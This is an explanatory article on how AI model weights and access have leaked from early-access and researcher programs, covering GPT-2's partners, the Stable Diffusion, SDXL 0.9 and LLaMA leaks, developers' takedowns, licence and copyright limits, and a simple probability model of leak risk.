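# Leaks from early-access and researcher-access programs for AI models

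## What early-access programs hand out, and what can leak

An early-access program lets selected outsiders use an AI developer's model before its general release. A researcher-access program gives approved researchers a model that the public does not get. Participants in either, called testers here, may be university scientists, safety evaluators, customers, artists or contractors. Since 2022, some testers have passed on a model's files, or their own access to the model, to people the developer had not chosen.

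A spokesperson for the AI company Anthropic called work with a small group of early-access customers "standard practice across the industry" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*).

### Why developers let outsiders in

One reason for early access is safety testing. In December 2024 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, invited safety researchers to apply for access to its next models, o3 and o3-mini. The program's announcement, *Early access for safety testing*, asked for new evaluations and for controlled demonstrations of serious harm that the models could do without added safeguards. OpenAI said the program would add to its formal testing, not replace it.

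Governments, regulators and customers can also put more trust in a safety claim when independent testers have had the means to check it, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. Developers who sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to giving outside evaluators "appropriate" access, and the code treats 20 business days or more as an appropriate time for most evaluations. The outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less to test it.

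Researchers also want access for their own work. For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) interviewed twelve AI researchers. Seven of them, all based mainly at universities, said that a lack of suitable access could stop a project from going ahead. A forum post, *Model access for third-parties*, argues that the gap between the access developers give their employees and the access they give outsiders may grow, and that closing it should be a top priority for safety researchers outside the companies.

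Companies also have commercial reasons for giving early access. Testers find faults and suggest features, and OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (2024) let the company use any feedback they give without restriction. Early access is also publicity. Anthropic planned a two-day retreat in the English countryside for the heads of large European companies to try unreleased Claude capabilities. Nolan describes the event as part of the company's drive to sell to large corporate customers.

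The remaining reason is computer security. A model that finds holes in software can help both the people who patch them and the people who break in through them, so a developer may give defenders access first. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives companies and other organisations that look after critical software access to an unreleased model, which Anthropic describes as a "head start" for defenders. OpenAI describes a program with a similar aim in *Trusted Access for Cyber*.

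These motives lead to different choices of testers. Publicity requires many testers who have an audience, but a head start for defenders only works while the group is fairly small and its members keep the model to themselves.

### Weights, keys and gates

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, stored in files. A researcher who copies those files to a university server can run the model there without contacting the developer again. The files can be very large, but a recipient can shrink them by quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits, so that the model runs on cheaper hardware.

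Most testers never receive the model's weights. They use an API, which lets their software send requests to a model hosted elsewhere. Each request includes a credential to prove that the sender is entitled to use the service. The credential is usually a key, a long string of characters, and anyone who copies it can also send requests.

The gate is the step where the developer decides who gets access. It may be a contract, an invitation or a licence that the user accepts with a click. OpenAI's gate for o3 and o3-mini was an online form. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI confirms new frontier models o3 and o3-mini*, applicants gave their research focus and past experience, linked to their papers and code, and explained what they planned to do with the model. Revocation is the withdrawal of access. The developer disables a tester's key, and the tester's next request fails.

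Weights, access and information can each leak. In a weight leak, someone passes on the model's files, as happened with Meta's LLaMA in March 2023, and nobody can recall a copy once it is out. In an access leak, someone passes on the ability to use a model that stays on a server, as when a group of artists opened OpenAI's video generator Sora to the public in November 2024. The developer can end this kind of leak by revoking access. Information leaks include screenshots, unreleased test results and a model's name. Some are harmless, but Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator's notes on how to get past a model's safeguards could help an attacker. Leaked information doesn't let anyone run the model, though, so the cases that follow are weight leaks and access leaks.

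### Handing over files or hosting the model

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes a model's weight file as both information, which people can inspect, copy and share, and a tool, which does useful work on a suitable computer. A developer can therefore let people use the tool without giving them the information. Under this arrangement, which Shevlane calls structured access, the developer limits what users may do with the model and prevents them from getting around those limits by altering it or building their own version. His early example is GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI kept on its own servers and opened to approved users.

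A developer could instead release some pieces of the software and withhold others. Shevlane doubts that this can work well, because no amount of information lets a user do only harmless things. Researchers at Microsoft once published a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, because they worried about offensive replies. The release was useless to users until they found a substitute for that code online, and then they had the whole chatbot.

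Anyone who holds a model's files can copy them, and so can anyone who receives a copy. A user of a hosted model gets only its answers, but can train another model to imitate them, a practice known as distillation. Bucknall and Trager warned in 2023 that even the ability to send prompts and collect answers could help a model's capabilities spread, and OpenAI forbids early-access testers to distil its models. Distillation takes more effort than copying files, though, and produces only an approximation of the original model.

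Hosting a model also lets its developer record how it is used. OpenAI tells its testers that it may review their prompts and the model's completions, and a developer who keeps such logs might notice if requests using one key suddenly come from many places. Shevlane notes that the developer cannot directly monitor a model's use once it runs on someone else's hardware.

Access to a hosted model is also easier to revoke than access to files. OpenAI can stop a tester's access without notice, while a developer who has handed over files can ask for their deletion but cannot check that it happened. Licences that expire and weights that only work well with a secret key are partial remedies, but Shevlane expects them to be less secure than hosting and calls the whole effort an uphill struggle. Even with hosting, somebody has to remember to withdraw the access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party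 Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study for the London think tank RUSI, lists seven categories of risk. One is "access persistence", in which someone exploits an account that still works after the agreed period has ended. Charnock and colleagues recommend temporary accounts that expire automatically.

The considerations so far favour hosting, but hosting can restrict research. A chat window or a basic API permits sampling, in which the user sends a prompt and reads the answer. That is enough for a good deal of work on how a model behaves, but some research needs more access. Fine-tuning means training the model further on new examples, for instance to find out whether a little retraining brings out a dangerous skill. Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from the computations inside it, so researchers need to read the model's internal values,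 and often to change them and watch what happens.

Bucknall and Trager sorted 66 papers on AI safety by how the researchers had accessed the models they studied. In 32 papers the researchers' own organisation had built the model, in 22 they used models with openly available files, and in 6 they used an API alone (the other 6 mixed these routes). None of the 19 papers on alignment (the effort to make models behave as their users want) or the 25 on interpretability relied on an API alone. Five of the six API-only papers evaluated models' behaviour. These findings explain why a researcher in 2022 or 2023 would ask for a model's files. The count stops in April 2023, and hosted services have since added features, including fine-tuning of OpenAI's GPT-4o, so the gap between using an API and having the files is probably narrower now.

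Bucknall and Trager's interviewees disagreed about how much of this research could move to a hosted model. One thought that some studies of a model's internal structure could go ahead without anyone seeing the exact numbers, while another expected any tool for such studies to reveal a lot about the model's design. Bucknall and Trager propose "research APIs" that would give more sensitive kinds of access to researchers who have earned more trust. GovAI's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* describes a simple version of this idea, in which special logins give researchers deeper access than paying customers have.

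Charnock and colleagues divide access into black-box (prompts and answers), grey-box (some view of the internals, or fine-tuning on the tester's own data) and white-box (full access to the internal computations). They argue that a developer can reduce the risks of even white-box access by offering it through an API, so that the weights never leave its servers, or by having the evaluators work on site. If they are right, developers have much less reason to send files to researchers. They concede that some helpful privacy tools, such as secure enclaves (sealed-off areas of a computer), are still too slow and cumbersome for reliable use at scale.

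Deeper hosted access, though, may give an evaluator a "helpful-only" model, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests, or permission to switch off the filters around it. Charnock and colleagues mention that a malicious evaluator could use such a model to help with a cyberattack. A friend who borrowed the evaluator's key could do the same, so leaked access from a safety tester may well be worse than leaked access from an ordinary customer.

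Shevlane also addresses objections to hosting itself. He grants that a small developer or a university laboratory may be unable to manage the servers and software, and suggests a shared platform that would host models for many of them. Another objection is that structured access concentrates power, since the developer alone decides who may do what. He replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules, but until they do, the developer remains in charge.

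### Leaks by testers and other ways out

A model that turns up on a public download site may have been leaked through a tester, stolen by an outsider, or taken by an employee. Hurel and colleagues give an example of how thieves use credentials. In August 2025, Google reported that attackers had stolen access tokens belonging to Salesloft's sales chatbot, Drift, and used them to take large volumes of customer data from companies that had connected the chatbot to their records. In a case involving an employee, US prosecutors charged a former Google worker with economic espionage and the theft of trade secrets about the company's AI supercomputing centres.

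A leak by a tester differs from both theft by an outsider and a leak by an employee. The developer chose to give the tester access, so defences against intruders do not help much, and the tester has none of an employee's ties to the company. A promise, perhaps a contract, and the risk of being caught discourage the tester from leaking. The categories can overlap. If a thief tricks a tester into handing over a key, the act is theft, but the thief gained access through the program. Hurel and colleagues classify the LLaMA leak as accidental exposure, which describes Meta's part in it but leaves out whoever posted the files.

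Material can also leak through simple publishing mistakes, as happened at Anthropic in March 2026. The company kept draft posts, images and documents for its website in a content management system, the software it uses to publish pages. According to *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* (Nolan, 2026), this system made every uploaded file public unless someone set it to private, and anyone who knew the right request to send could fetch the files without a login. Alexandre Pauwels, a security researcher at the University of Cambridge who reviewed the material for Fortune magazine, found close to 3,000 files that Anthropic had never published on its news or research pages.

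Most of the files were leftovers such as banners and logos, but one was a draft announcement of an unreleased model, Claude Mythos. In the draft, Anthropic described the model as far ahead of any other in cyber capabilities and planned to give it first to a small group of early-access users. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) reports that two versions of the draft circulated online, identical except that the second called the model Capybara and mistakenly kept the name Mythos in a subtitle. The plan for the executives' retreat was in the same store.

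Fortune alerted Anthropic on Thursday 26 March, and the company closed off public access to the files. It blamed "human error in the CMS configuration" and said that the drafts did not involve its core infrastructure, AI systems, customer data or security architecture. The company's account fits that of the outside reviewers, who reported no weights or credentials among the files. Nolan traces the exposure to the settings of the publishing system, not to any early-access customer. The public learned that a model existed but could not use it. Within days Anthropic also mistakenly released the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*. Claude Code is a program people use to work with Anthropic's models, and its source code is separate from the models' weights.

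## The first researcher releases: GPT-2, Stable Diffusion and SDXL 0.9, 2019 to 2023

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that continues whatever text a user types. It had trained the model in four sizes, from 124 million to about 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). At first the company published only the smallest, because it feared people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. It released the second size in May and the third in August. ADTmag's *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model* (2019) dates the largest model's release to 5 November.

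### GPT-2 and its four partners

Four research institutions worked with GPT-2 models before OpenAI released them to the public. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) gives OpenAI's account of the arrangement. Cornell University studied how easily readers fall for disinformation written by a model. A centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined how extremists might use GPT-2. The University of Oregon studied the model's biases, and the University of Texas at Austin tested how well statistical methods could detect its text.

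OpenAI gave partners the model under a legal agreement, let them sample from it through a secure interface, or did both, so some partners may never have had the model files.

OpenAI negotiated the agreements at length. According to Solaiman and colleagues, a partner could use the model only for purposes listed in its contract and could not pass it to anyone else. It had to report on its research every four weeks and send OpenAI any paper 30 days before submitting it to a publisher. OpenAI could block publication, but only on safety grounds. Access ended automatically with the evaluation period. OpenAI accepted very little liability, while the partner's liability was unlimited, so a university that allowed the model to leak could in principle have faced a claim of any size.

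The partners also had some influence over the release. In August 2019 OpenAI said it planned to publish the full model "in a few months", but that a partner's findings might change the plan. Readers in Cornell's study later gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next-largest model. OpenAI said this small difference made it more inclined to publish. Middlebury's researchers showed, using four ideologies, that extremists could train GPT-2 further to write propaganda.

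No leak from any of the four partners is on record. Six months after the announcement, OpenAI wrote that nobody had yet publicly released a language model of the full size. In November it released the model itself and said it had kept to its original staged plan. These statements don't rule out that a researcher privately gave a colleague a copy, but nothing suggests that the partners' files reached the public early.

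Anyone who wanted a large GPT-2 also had less need for a leak from one of OpenAI's partners once a similar model was public. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. One student, Connor Leahy of the Technical University of Munich, planned to publish his replica but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Students at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that outsiders could build one.

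Negotiating a separate contract with each institution was slow. Solaiman and colleagues suggested vetting researchers once and giving them several models on the same terms, but warned that each added partner raises the chance of a premature release. Three years later, Stability AI gave researchers access to its files on a much larger scale.

### Stable Diffusion reaches 4chan early

Stable Diffusion makes pictures from written descriptions. Researchers at the company Runway and at LMU Munich led its development with Stability AI, a London start-up. On 10 August 2022, Kirn (2022) reported in *Stable Diffusion, generative AI tool, now available in public release* that the developers had published the code and opened the model to academic researchers. The weights were not yet public. In its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, Stability AI told researchers to request access, after which they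 could download the weights from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Stability AI promised a public release "soon".

More than 10,000 beta testers were already making 1.7 million images a day with a hosted version of Stable Diffusion, which they could use without the model's files. Anyone who wanted to run the model themselves needed the files, and many people had suitable hardware. The model ran in less than 10 GB of memory on a consumer graphics card and produced a picture in a few seconds.

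Copies of the weights then appeared on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* dates the incident to 17 August, a week after the researcher stage began. The public release followed on 22 August, according to Open Future's *Stable Diffusion text to image generator released under an open license* (2022).

The exact day of the leak is uncertain. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, puts it 12 days after the "initial hosted release". Twelve days after 10 August is 22 August, when the leak would no longer have been early. If she was counting from the start of the hosted test, the leak could still have happened on 17 August, but the test would then have started on 5 August, a date neither source gives. The accounts agree that the weights leaked before the developers meant to publish them.

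Nobody has publicly identified the person who posted the Stable Diffusion files. It is reasonable to guess that an approved researcher leaked them, based on the timing: the researchers had just received copies, and there were probably many of them. But the developers also had the weights, and Hugging Face was hosting them.

Solaiman, who had led OpenAI's GPT-2 report and by 2023 worked at Hugging Face, explains that such a gate is weak because researchers share things within their own circles. A developer cannot fully monitor whether someone shares a screen, lends a login or sends the weights to a person without approval. She still considers a gate worth having for downloadable models because it makes sharing somewhat harder. For staged releases, she advises developers to prevent leaks and build in safety measures from the start.

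According to the AI Incident Database, 4chan users made pornographic deepfakes of celebrities with the model. ActuIA, a French trade publication, also describes a leak before the public release and the use of the model on 4chan to make nude images. The database entry relies on a single TechCrunch article about the model's first week of rapid uptake, so some of the pictures may date from after the public release. It is hard to say how many the leak made possible.

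Stability AI went ahead with its launch, and its *Stable Diffusion Public Release* does not mention a leak. It recommends version 1.4 of the weights, which had received only "a few extra training steps" beyond the version 1.3 that researchers got. The company added a licence that made users responsible for ethical and legal use, and a classifier that removed unwanted images. The classifier was part of the surrounding software, so it gave no protection against someone who had only the leaked weights, and a determined user of the official release could switch it off.

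### SDXL 0.9 and the click-through licence

In late June 2023 Stability AI announced SDXL 0.9, a much larger image model that still ran on a good home computer. Anyone could use it immediately through Clipdrop, the company's website, and API customers were to get it within days. Access to the weights was stricter than before, and researchers had to apply on Hugging Face with an academic email address. The company said it would limit the files to research for a short period while it collected feedback, then release version 1.0 openly in mid-July.

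People could already make pictures with the model, so the access restriction protected little besides the files. With the files, they could also run the model without paying, train it on their own images and build tools around it before the official launch.

Applicants also had to accept a licence, which the download page labelled "Researcher Early Access". Stability AI's *SDXL 0.9 Research License Agreement* allowed only non-commercial research. It was personal to the licensee, who could not distribute, publish, host or otherwise make the weights available without the company's written consent. It also prohibited military use, surveillance, biometric processing and getting around security measures or restrictions on use. A breach ended the licence automatically, and the licensee had to cover the company's losses and legal fees from claims arising from a violation.

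OpenAI's GPT-2 agreement required more than the SDXL licence, which did not require regular reports or tell licensees how to store the files. The SDXL licence's termination clause did not order them to delete their copies. OpenAI had also negotiated with four institutions it knew by name, while an SDXL applicant could accept the licence alone at a computer. The licence could also bind an employer, but only if the applicant had the authority to sign for it.

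The files were on torrent sites, where users download pieces of a file from one another, within about two weeks of the announcement. Civitai (2023), a website where hobbyists share image models, reported this in a guide that it started on 7 July and updated over the following days. Civitai also reported that a number of testers and "community creators" had early access. It had uploaded a copy to its own site but kept it closed until Stability AI gave permission. Nobody has publicly identified the person who made the torrent. It may not have been a researcher who got access through the application form, since the early users included creators as well as academics.

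Civitai warned that people were taking advantage of the demand by circulating malicious files under the name of SDXL. It told readers to avoid suspicious files in the older "ckpt" format because Stability AI would publish only in "safetensors". A ckpt file can contain code that runs when someone opens it, while a safetensors file holds only the numbers that make up the model. Users who went looking for the leaked model risked infecting their computers, and those without access had no official download to compare a file against.

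Stability AI's public response was inconsistent. On 9 July Civitai noted that the company had opened the 0.9 download to everyone, subject to the licence, without any announcement that Civitai could find. Two days later the application form was back, but Stability AI was accepting every application. The company may have lifted the restriction because the torrent had made it pointless, which would fit the timing, but it apparently never gave its reasons.

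Stability AI also tried to get copies taken down. In a Hugging Face discussion titled *Legal issue(s)*, multimodalart, a Hugging Face staff member, passed on Stability AI's request that a user remove leaked SDXL files. Hugging Face would keep the user's whole collection private until the files were gone. The user deleted them, and multimodalart closed the case. Such requests work when a site's operator cooperates, but files shared by torrent have no single host that can remove them.

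Stability AI released SDXL 1.0 on 26 July, about a week later than Civitai had expected. That day Joe Penna, who worked for the company, predicted that some users would say 0.9 was better. He suggested telling them that 1.0 was designed to be easier to fine-tune.

### Did the coming release make testers careless?

Both of Stability AI's models leaked shortly before the public was due to get them or a close successor. One explanation is that testers see little reason to keep the secret at that point because they know a leak would do the developer little harm.

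The evidence mostly supports the claim that the leaks did little harm. If the database's date is right, the Stable Diffusion leak gave people nearly the same weights as the public version, five days early. The SDXL 0.9 leak came about 19 days before the full release. Within days, Stability AI still let anyone who applied have the leaked version, which it would hardly have done if it thought wider access would cause serious damage. But the leak did cause the company some trouble. It had files removed, perhaps because 0.9 was unfinished and its licence excluded commercial use, and it faced comparisons between 0.9 and the final version.

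The leaks also harmed other people, including celebrities shown in deepfakes made with Stable Diffusion the week before its public release. But the public release let far more people make such images, so the leak can account for only a small part of the harm from Stable Diffusion deepfakes. The malicious SDXL files are different, because the criminals behind them exploited the period when people wanted the model and had no easy official source.

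The coming release weakened the penalties, though it is harder to show that it influenced the testers. The surest penalty in the SDXL licence was losing the licence, and a researcher who expected version 1.0 in mid-July had only a few weeks of access to lose. The duty to cover Stability AI's losses was more serious on paper, but the company could enforce it only against someone it had identified.

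On the other hand, a coming release makes leaking less rewarding. Anyone willing to wait a fortnight would get Stable Diffusion free and legally, so a leaker would be breaching trust only to save strangers a short wait. Some people might do that for the credit of being first, or because they think models ought to be public. Without knowing who leaked either model, it is impossible to say whether the launch date influenced the leak.

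GPT-2 does not fit this explanation well. Its partners knew from August 2019 that OpenAI planned to publish within months, and by October the release was only weeks away, though they may not have known the date. They do not seem to have leaked anything, so an approaching release is not enough to make testers careless.

The comparison supports few firm conclusions, however, because the GPT-2 program differed from the later ones in many ways. It had four partners, their contracts carried unlimited liability, and some may have had access only to the interface. Their results could also affect the release, which gave them a reason to respect the process. Stability AI dealt with a larger, looser group within a hobbyist community that badly wanted the files. Any of these differences might explain why its models leaked and GPT-2 did not. A fair test would also include early releases that stayed secret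 until launch, but the press has little reason to write about those.

These releases are weak evidence of how testers would treat a model that the developer means to keep closed. Someone who shares a file that everyone will have next week might refuse to share one that the developer considers dangerous. But testers might also be more likely to leak a closed model, because a leak would be the only way for the public to get it and a buyer would pay more for it. Stability AI could react mildly to the SDXL leak, by accepting every applicant, because it was about to give the model away. A developer that never intends to publish its model does not have that option.

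## The LLaMA leak of March 2023

On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models that approved researchers could download. About a week later the files were on 4chan, the message board where Stable Diffusion's weights had appeared the previous summer. Stability AI had been about to publish its model anyway, but Meta had announced no date for releasing LLaMA to the public.

### Meta's program

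Meta offered LLaMA in four sizes, with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters (*Introducing LLaMA*, 2023). In the accompanying paper, *LLaMA*, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) reported that the 13-billion-parameter version beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on most benchmarks (standard tests) at a tenth of the size, and that it could run on a single graphics processor. A university group without a large computing cluster could therefore study it, as could a hobbyist who obtained the files.

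Meta said few researchers could afford to train or run large language models, and that this slowed work on known faults such as bias, offensive text and false information. It also wanted to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse", so it chose a non-commercial licence for research and promised to decide on applications case by case. People in academia, government, civil-society organisations and industrial research laboratories could apply.

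Applicants requested access through a Google form. According to the instructions on Meta's *LLaMA* code page, an approved applicant received an email with a signed link, a web address that carries its own authorisation and so works for anyone who has it. The applicant pasted the link into a short script called download.sh, which fetched the weights.

Meta had run a similar program the year before for OPT-175B, an earlier language model. Between May and late July 2022, more than 4,500 people and institutions asked for access, and Meta approved 668 "entities" in 49 countries, including about 300 universities and 80 industrial laboratories (Meta, 2022). The company was used to sending large files to hundreds of recipients, whereas OpenAI had four partners for GPT-2.

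The restrictions annoyed some people from the start. On the day of the announcement, a user on Meta's page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, asked the company to publish at least the LLaMA models that were no better than ones it had already released. The next day another user objected that Meta's rules shut out independent researchers and people in countries without big institutions.

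### From the first approvals to 4chan

On 1 March, applicants on the same GitHub page were still asking whether Meta had approved anyone. By the early hours of 2 March (UTC), some were reporting trouble with the download script or with running the models, and one said they had been approved but had no working download. Meta therefore seems to have sent out a large batch of approvals at about that time.

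The leak followed almost immediately, when a user called "llamanon" shared a torrent in a long-running 4chan thread about AI chatbots. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta's LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* puts the post at about 9:45 pm Indian time on Thursday 2 March, or 16:15 Universal Time. The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* and CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* both date it to Friday 3 March, the date most people give. A GitHub timestamp supports Thursday, because it shows that someone offered the torrent to Meta there at 23:05 Universal Time on 2 March.

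That offer was a pull request, a proposal to change a software project's files. Titled "Save bandwidth by using a torrent to distribute more efficiently", it would have added the torrent link to Meta's official page beside the application form. Analytics India Magazine took it as a dig at the application process. A second pull request offered an alternative set of weights. By the end of Friday, another user had told Meta that it might as well release the model to everyone, since the form now delayed only the people willing to fill it in.

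Reports differ on which sizes leaked. Analytics India Magazine mentions only the smallest and the largest, while *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the torrent as the entire package. The torrent that spread almost certainly contained all four sizes. Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher, posted a guide on GitHub as shawwn that listed files for all four, totaling 235 gigabytes. When he pointed his torrent software at the folder, it accepted the files and began sharing them at once, so he knew they matched the torrent's. He estimated that the torrent would take about six hours to download at 11 megabytes a second, which also fits 235 gigabytes. The smallest and largest models alone would have taken under four hours.

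Presser's list includes a 30-billion-parameter model, while Meta's announcement gives its size as 33 billion. These are the same model, since Meta's own download script used the smaller number. The original post by llamanon may have offered only two sizes, and someone may have added the others within a day or two.

The files were genuine. Matthew Di Ferrante, an engineer, compared the leaked version with the one Meta distributed and told The Verge that they matched.

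### The link in the torrent

The best clue to the leaker's identity came from Presser, who described his part in an interview with The Verge and later published the transcript under the name shawwn. He had started downloading the torrent, saw that it would take more than 16 hours, and looked through the pieces he already had. He found a working download link that Meta had sent to the leaker. He used it to download the files directly from Meta's servers at 220 megabytes a second and was experimenting with the model within about half an hour.

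Presser then announced the link publicly, and Meta shut it off about two hours later. He recorded the shut-off at 2:43 a.m. US Central time on *llama-dl*, his GitHub page for the download. By 3:58 he had copied all the files to Cloudflare's storage service and changed his script to fetch them from there. He chose Cloudflare because it does not charge for outgoing data, which can cost thousands of dollars when many people download a large model. His announcement passed 140,000 views, and he assumed that thousands of people had used the copy.

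Closing the link made little difference, because anyone who had used it already held the weights.

Presser did not think the leaker worked for Meta. He expected Meta had made a separate link for each approved applicant and could identify the leaker by checking the link in the torrent against its list. Analytics India Magazine reported that llamanon had left a "unique identifier code" in the leaked model, and that Meta used the code to trace leakers. The code was probably the same link, which was in a script distributed with the weights, not in the weights themselves.

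Even with a successful match, Meta would have learned only whose link it was. The approved person, a colleague with access to the same folder, or someone who had been forwarded the email could have posted the torrent. Meta refused to discuss the origin of the leak with The Verge, and the press reports from that month identify the leaker only by the 4chan handle.

Unlike the leaker, Presser had no approval from Meta and had made it no promises. He admitted in his guide that using another person's private link might be illegal. He expected Meta to leave people like him alone, because pursuing them would hurt its reputation among researchers. He acted because he wanted individual programmers to have the same tools as professionals. He accepted that sharing models like this might become dangerous within the next ten years, but thought it was not yet dangerous.

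### How Meta responded

Meta did not deny the leak. A spokesperson said in Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process", but that the release strategy still let the company "balance responsibility and openness". The spokesperson also said Meta had shared earlier language models in the same way. The leak would not lead Meta to give up its open research practices, according to Fortune's *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate* (2023).

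Meta tried to have copies removed. A Hugging Face staff member, osanseviero, posted a notice on the site that Meta had asked for a LLaMA page to be removed as an "unauthorized distribution" that infringed its copyright. Vice quotes nearly identical wording but attributes the notice to GitHub, probably by mistake, since Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, shared it. Delangue warned users not to upload the weights.

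On 20 March 2023, more than two weeks after the torrent appeared, a company called OpSec Online sent GitHub a takedown notice on Meta's behalf. It used the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law that encourages websites to remove material when a copyright owner complains. The notice targeted Presser's llama-dl page, which held a script that fetched the weights from elsewhere. OpSec covered this by accusing the site of "hosting and/or facilitating" downloads. It also wrote that most of the copies other users had made of the page infringed in the same way, so GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories (project folders), including Presser's.

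Removing 403 repositories made the files harder to find for people who were casually looking. It did nothing to the torrent.

In a letter dated 6 June, the leaders of the Senate's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law told Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that the leak had been predictable (US Senate letter, 2023). Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote that Meta should have known LLaMA would spread widely, and that the company appeared not to have carried out any meaningful risk assessment beforehand. They acknowledged that access to a full model permits research that closed systems make difficult, and that keeping AI within a few companies has its own dangers.

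The senators asked how many researchers Meta had approved and by what criteria, what safeguards were meant to stop the files from spreading, and whether Meta had considered an API or a restricted environment on its own computers instead. That last question is close to Shevlane's argument for hosting. The senators gave Meta until 15 June to answer.

Zuckerberg declined to comment to the press, but at a company meeting that week he repeated Meta's commitment to open science, according to VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*. Several experts VentureBeat interviewed sided with Meta. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, described the senators' letter as intimidation. He said other companies would notice the pressure and might stop supporting open models, even though the senators were not proposing a rule.

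### The limits of licences, copyright and secrecy

The leaker had probably accepted Meta's licence, so Meta could have sued that person for breaking it. The people who downloaded the torrent had not accepted the licence, and a contract like this normally binds only those who accept it.

Meta's lawyers may have had this gap in mind when they drafted the Llama 2 licence (2023) a few months later. It takes effect when a person accepts it or gets "access to the Llama Materials". Read literally, that includes someone who receives the files from a friend and never sees the terms, but it is much less certain that a court would hold such a person to them.

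Copyright is more powerful than a contract because it also binds people who never agreed to it. If copyright protects a model's weights, nobody may copy them without permission, wherever they found them. In its notice to GitHub, Meta said it owned the copyright "and/or" other exclusive rights in LLaMA, but did not explain why the weights would qualify for copyright.

There are serious arguments that copyright does not protect LLaMA's weights. In the United States, copyright protects human expression, not facts or methods of getting a result. No person chose the billions of numbers in LLaMA. An automatic procedure calculated them from text that other people had written. Someone defending Meta's claim could reply that its engineers chose the data, the design and the training procedure, and that copyright protects ordinary software, which is functional too. However, those choices may leave no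 recognisable trace in the numbers.

Meta's courtroom victories in 2025 did not settle who owns a model's finished weights. *Meta copyright AI success in recent legal battles* (Sookman, 2025) describes two rulings within a week on the training of Llama models. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms*, thirteen authors sued over the use of their books. On 25 June 2025, the court found Meta's use "highly transformative" and ruled for the company. That case was about whether Meta could copy books to train a model, and a company can win that right without gaining any right to stop others from copying the weights.

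A website that receives a notice has good reason to comply without deciding whether the claim is sound, so a removal by GitHub does not settle the question either.

Trade-secret law can protect valuable information that copyright does not cover, but only while the information stays secret. A developer can still claim files as a trade secret after sharing them with researchers who promise to keep them confidential, but it can hardly claim this once thousands of strangers have them. Meta could not make the model secret again, though it might still have claimed damages from the person who leaked it.

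### How likely was a leak?

The senators called the leak predictable, and some simple arithmetic supports them. Suppose that a developer sends a model's files to n people, and that each of them leaks the files with probability p, independently of the others. Each person keeps the files private with probability 1 − p. The chance that all n people do so is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one leak is

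1 − (1 − p)^n

The table shows the result for several group sizes and three values of p.

| Recipients | p = 0.01% | p = 0.1% | p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (OpenAI's partners for GPT-2) | 0.04% | 0.4% | 4% |
| 100 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 668 (Meta's approvals for OPT-175B by July 2022) | 6% | 49% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 26% | 95% | over 99.9% |

If each recipient has a 0.1% chance of leaking the files, a developer who sends them to 1,000 people is more likely than not to suffer a leak, even though most people would call a group trustworthy if 999 out of 1,000 members kept the files to themselves. To bring the risk below 10% for a group of that size, each recipient's chance of leaking would have to be below about 1 in 9,500.

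The number of researchers who had LLaMA is harder to determine. Meta's announcement of Llama 2 (2023) mentions more than 100,000 requests for access to the first model, but it doesn't give the number of approvals, which the senators had asked for in June. People sometimes treat the number of requests as the number of researchers who had the model.

In its earlier program for OPT-175B, Meta approved about 15% as many entities as it received requests, and the same share of 100,000 would be about 15,000. This estimate is weak because one approved entity may have covered several applicants and Meta may have changed its standards. The leak came in the first week, while the 100,000 requests built up over almost five months, so explaining the leak requires knowing how many people had the files by 2 March, perhaps a day after the large batch of approvals. If p is 0.1%, the chance of a leak would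 be 18% with 200 people and 39% with 500.

Even those figures overstate how well the formula fits the leak, because p should cover the whole time a recipient holds the files, and hardly anyone had held them for more than a few days. A leak that quick suggests somebody applied for LLaMA already intending to share it, or gave it to someone who intended to.

The formula assumes that every recipient is equally likely to leak, but recipients differ. If 999 of 1,000 recipients would never leak and one certainly would, the average p would still be 0.1%, but the chance of a leak would be 100%, not 63%. Randomly removing half the recipients would halve that risk, while screening the applications carefully might remove it.

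People also do not decide independently whether to leak. A laboratory may keep one copy on a shared server that dozens of students can read, so a single approval may create dozens of chances to leak. A rumour that the developer can trace copies might make everyone more careful at once. This kind of deterrence works on people who expect to be caught and have something to lose, such as a university job. It would not have worked on the LLaMA leaker, who included a personal download link with the weights, apparently without noticing.

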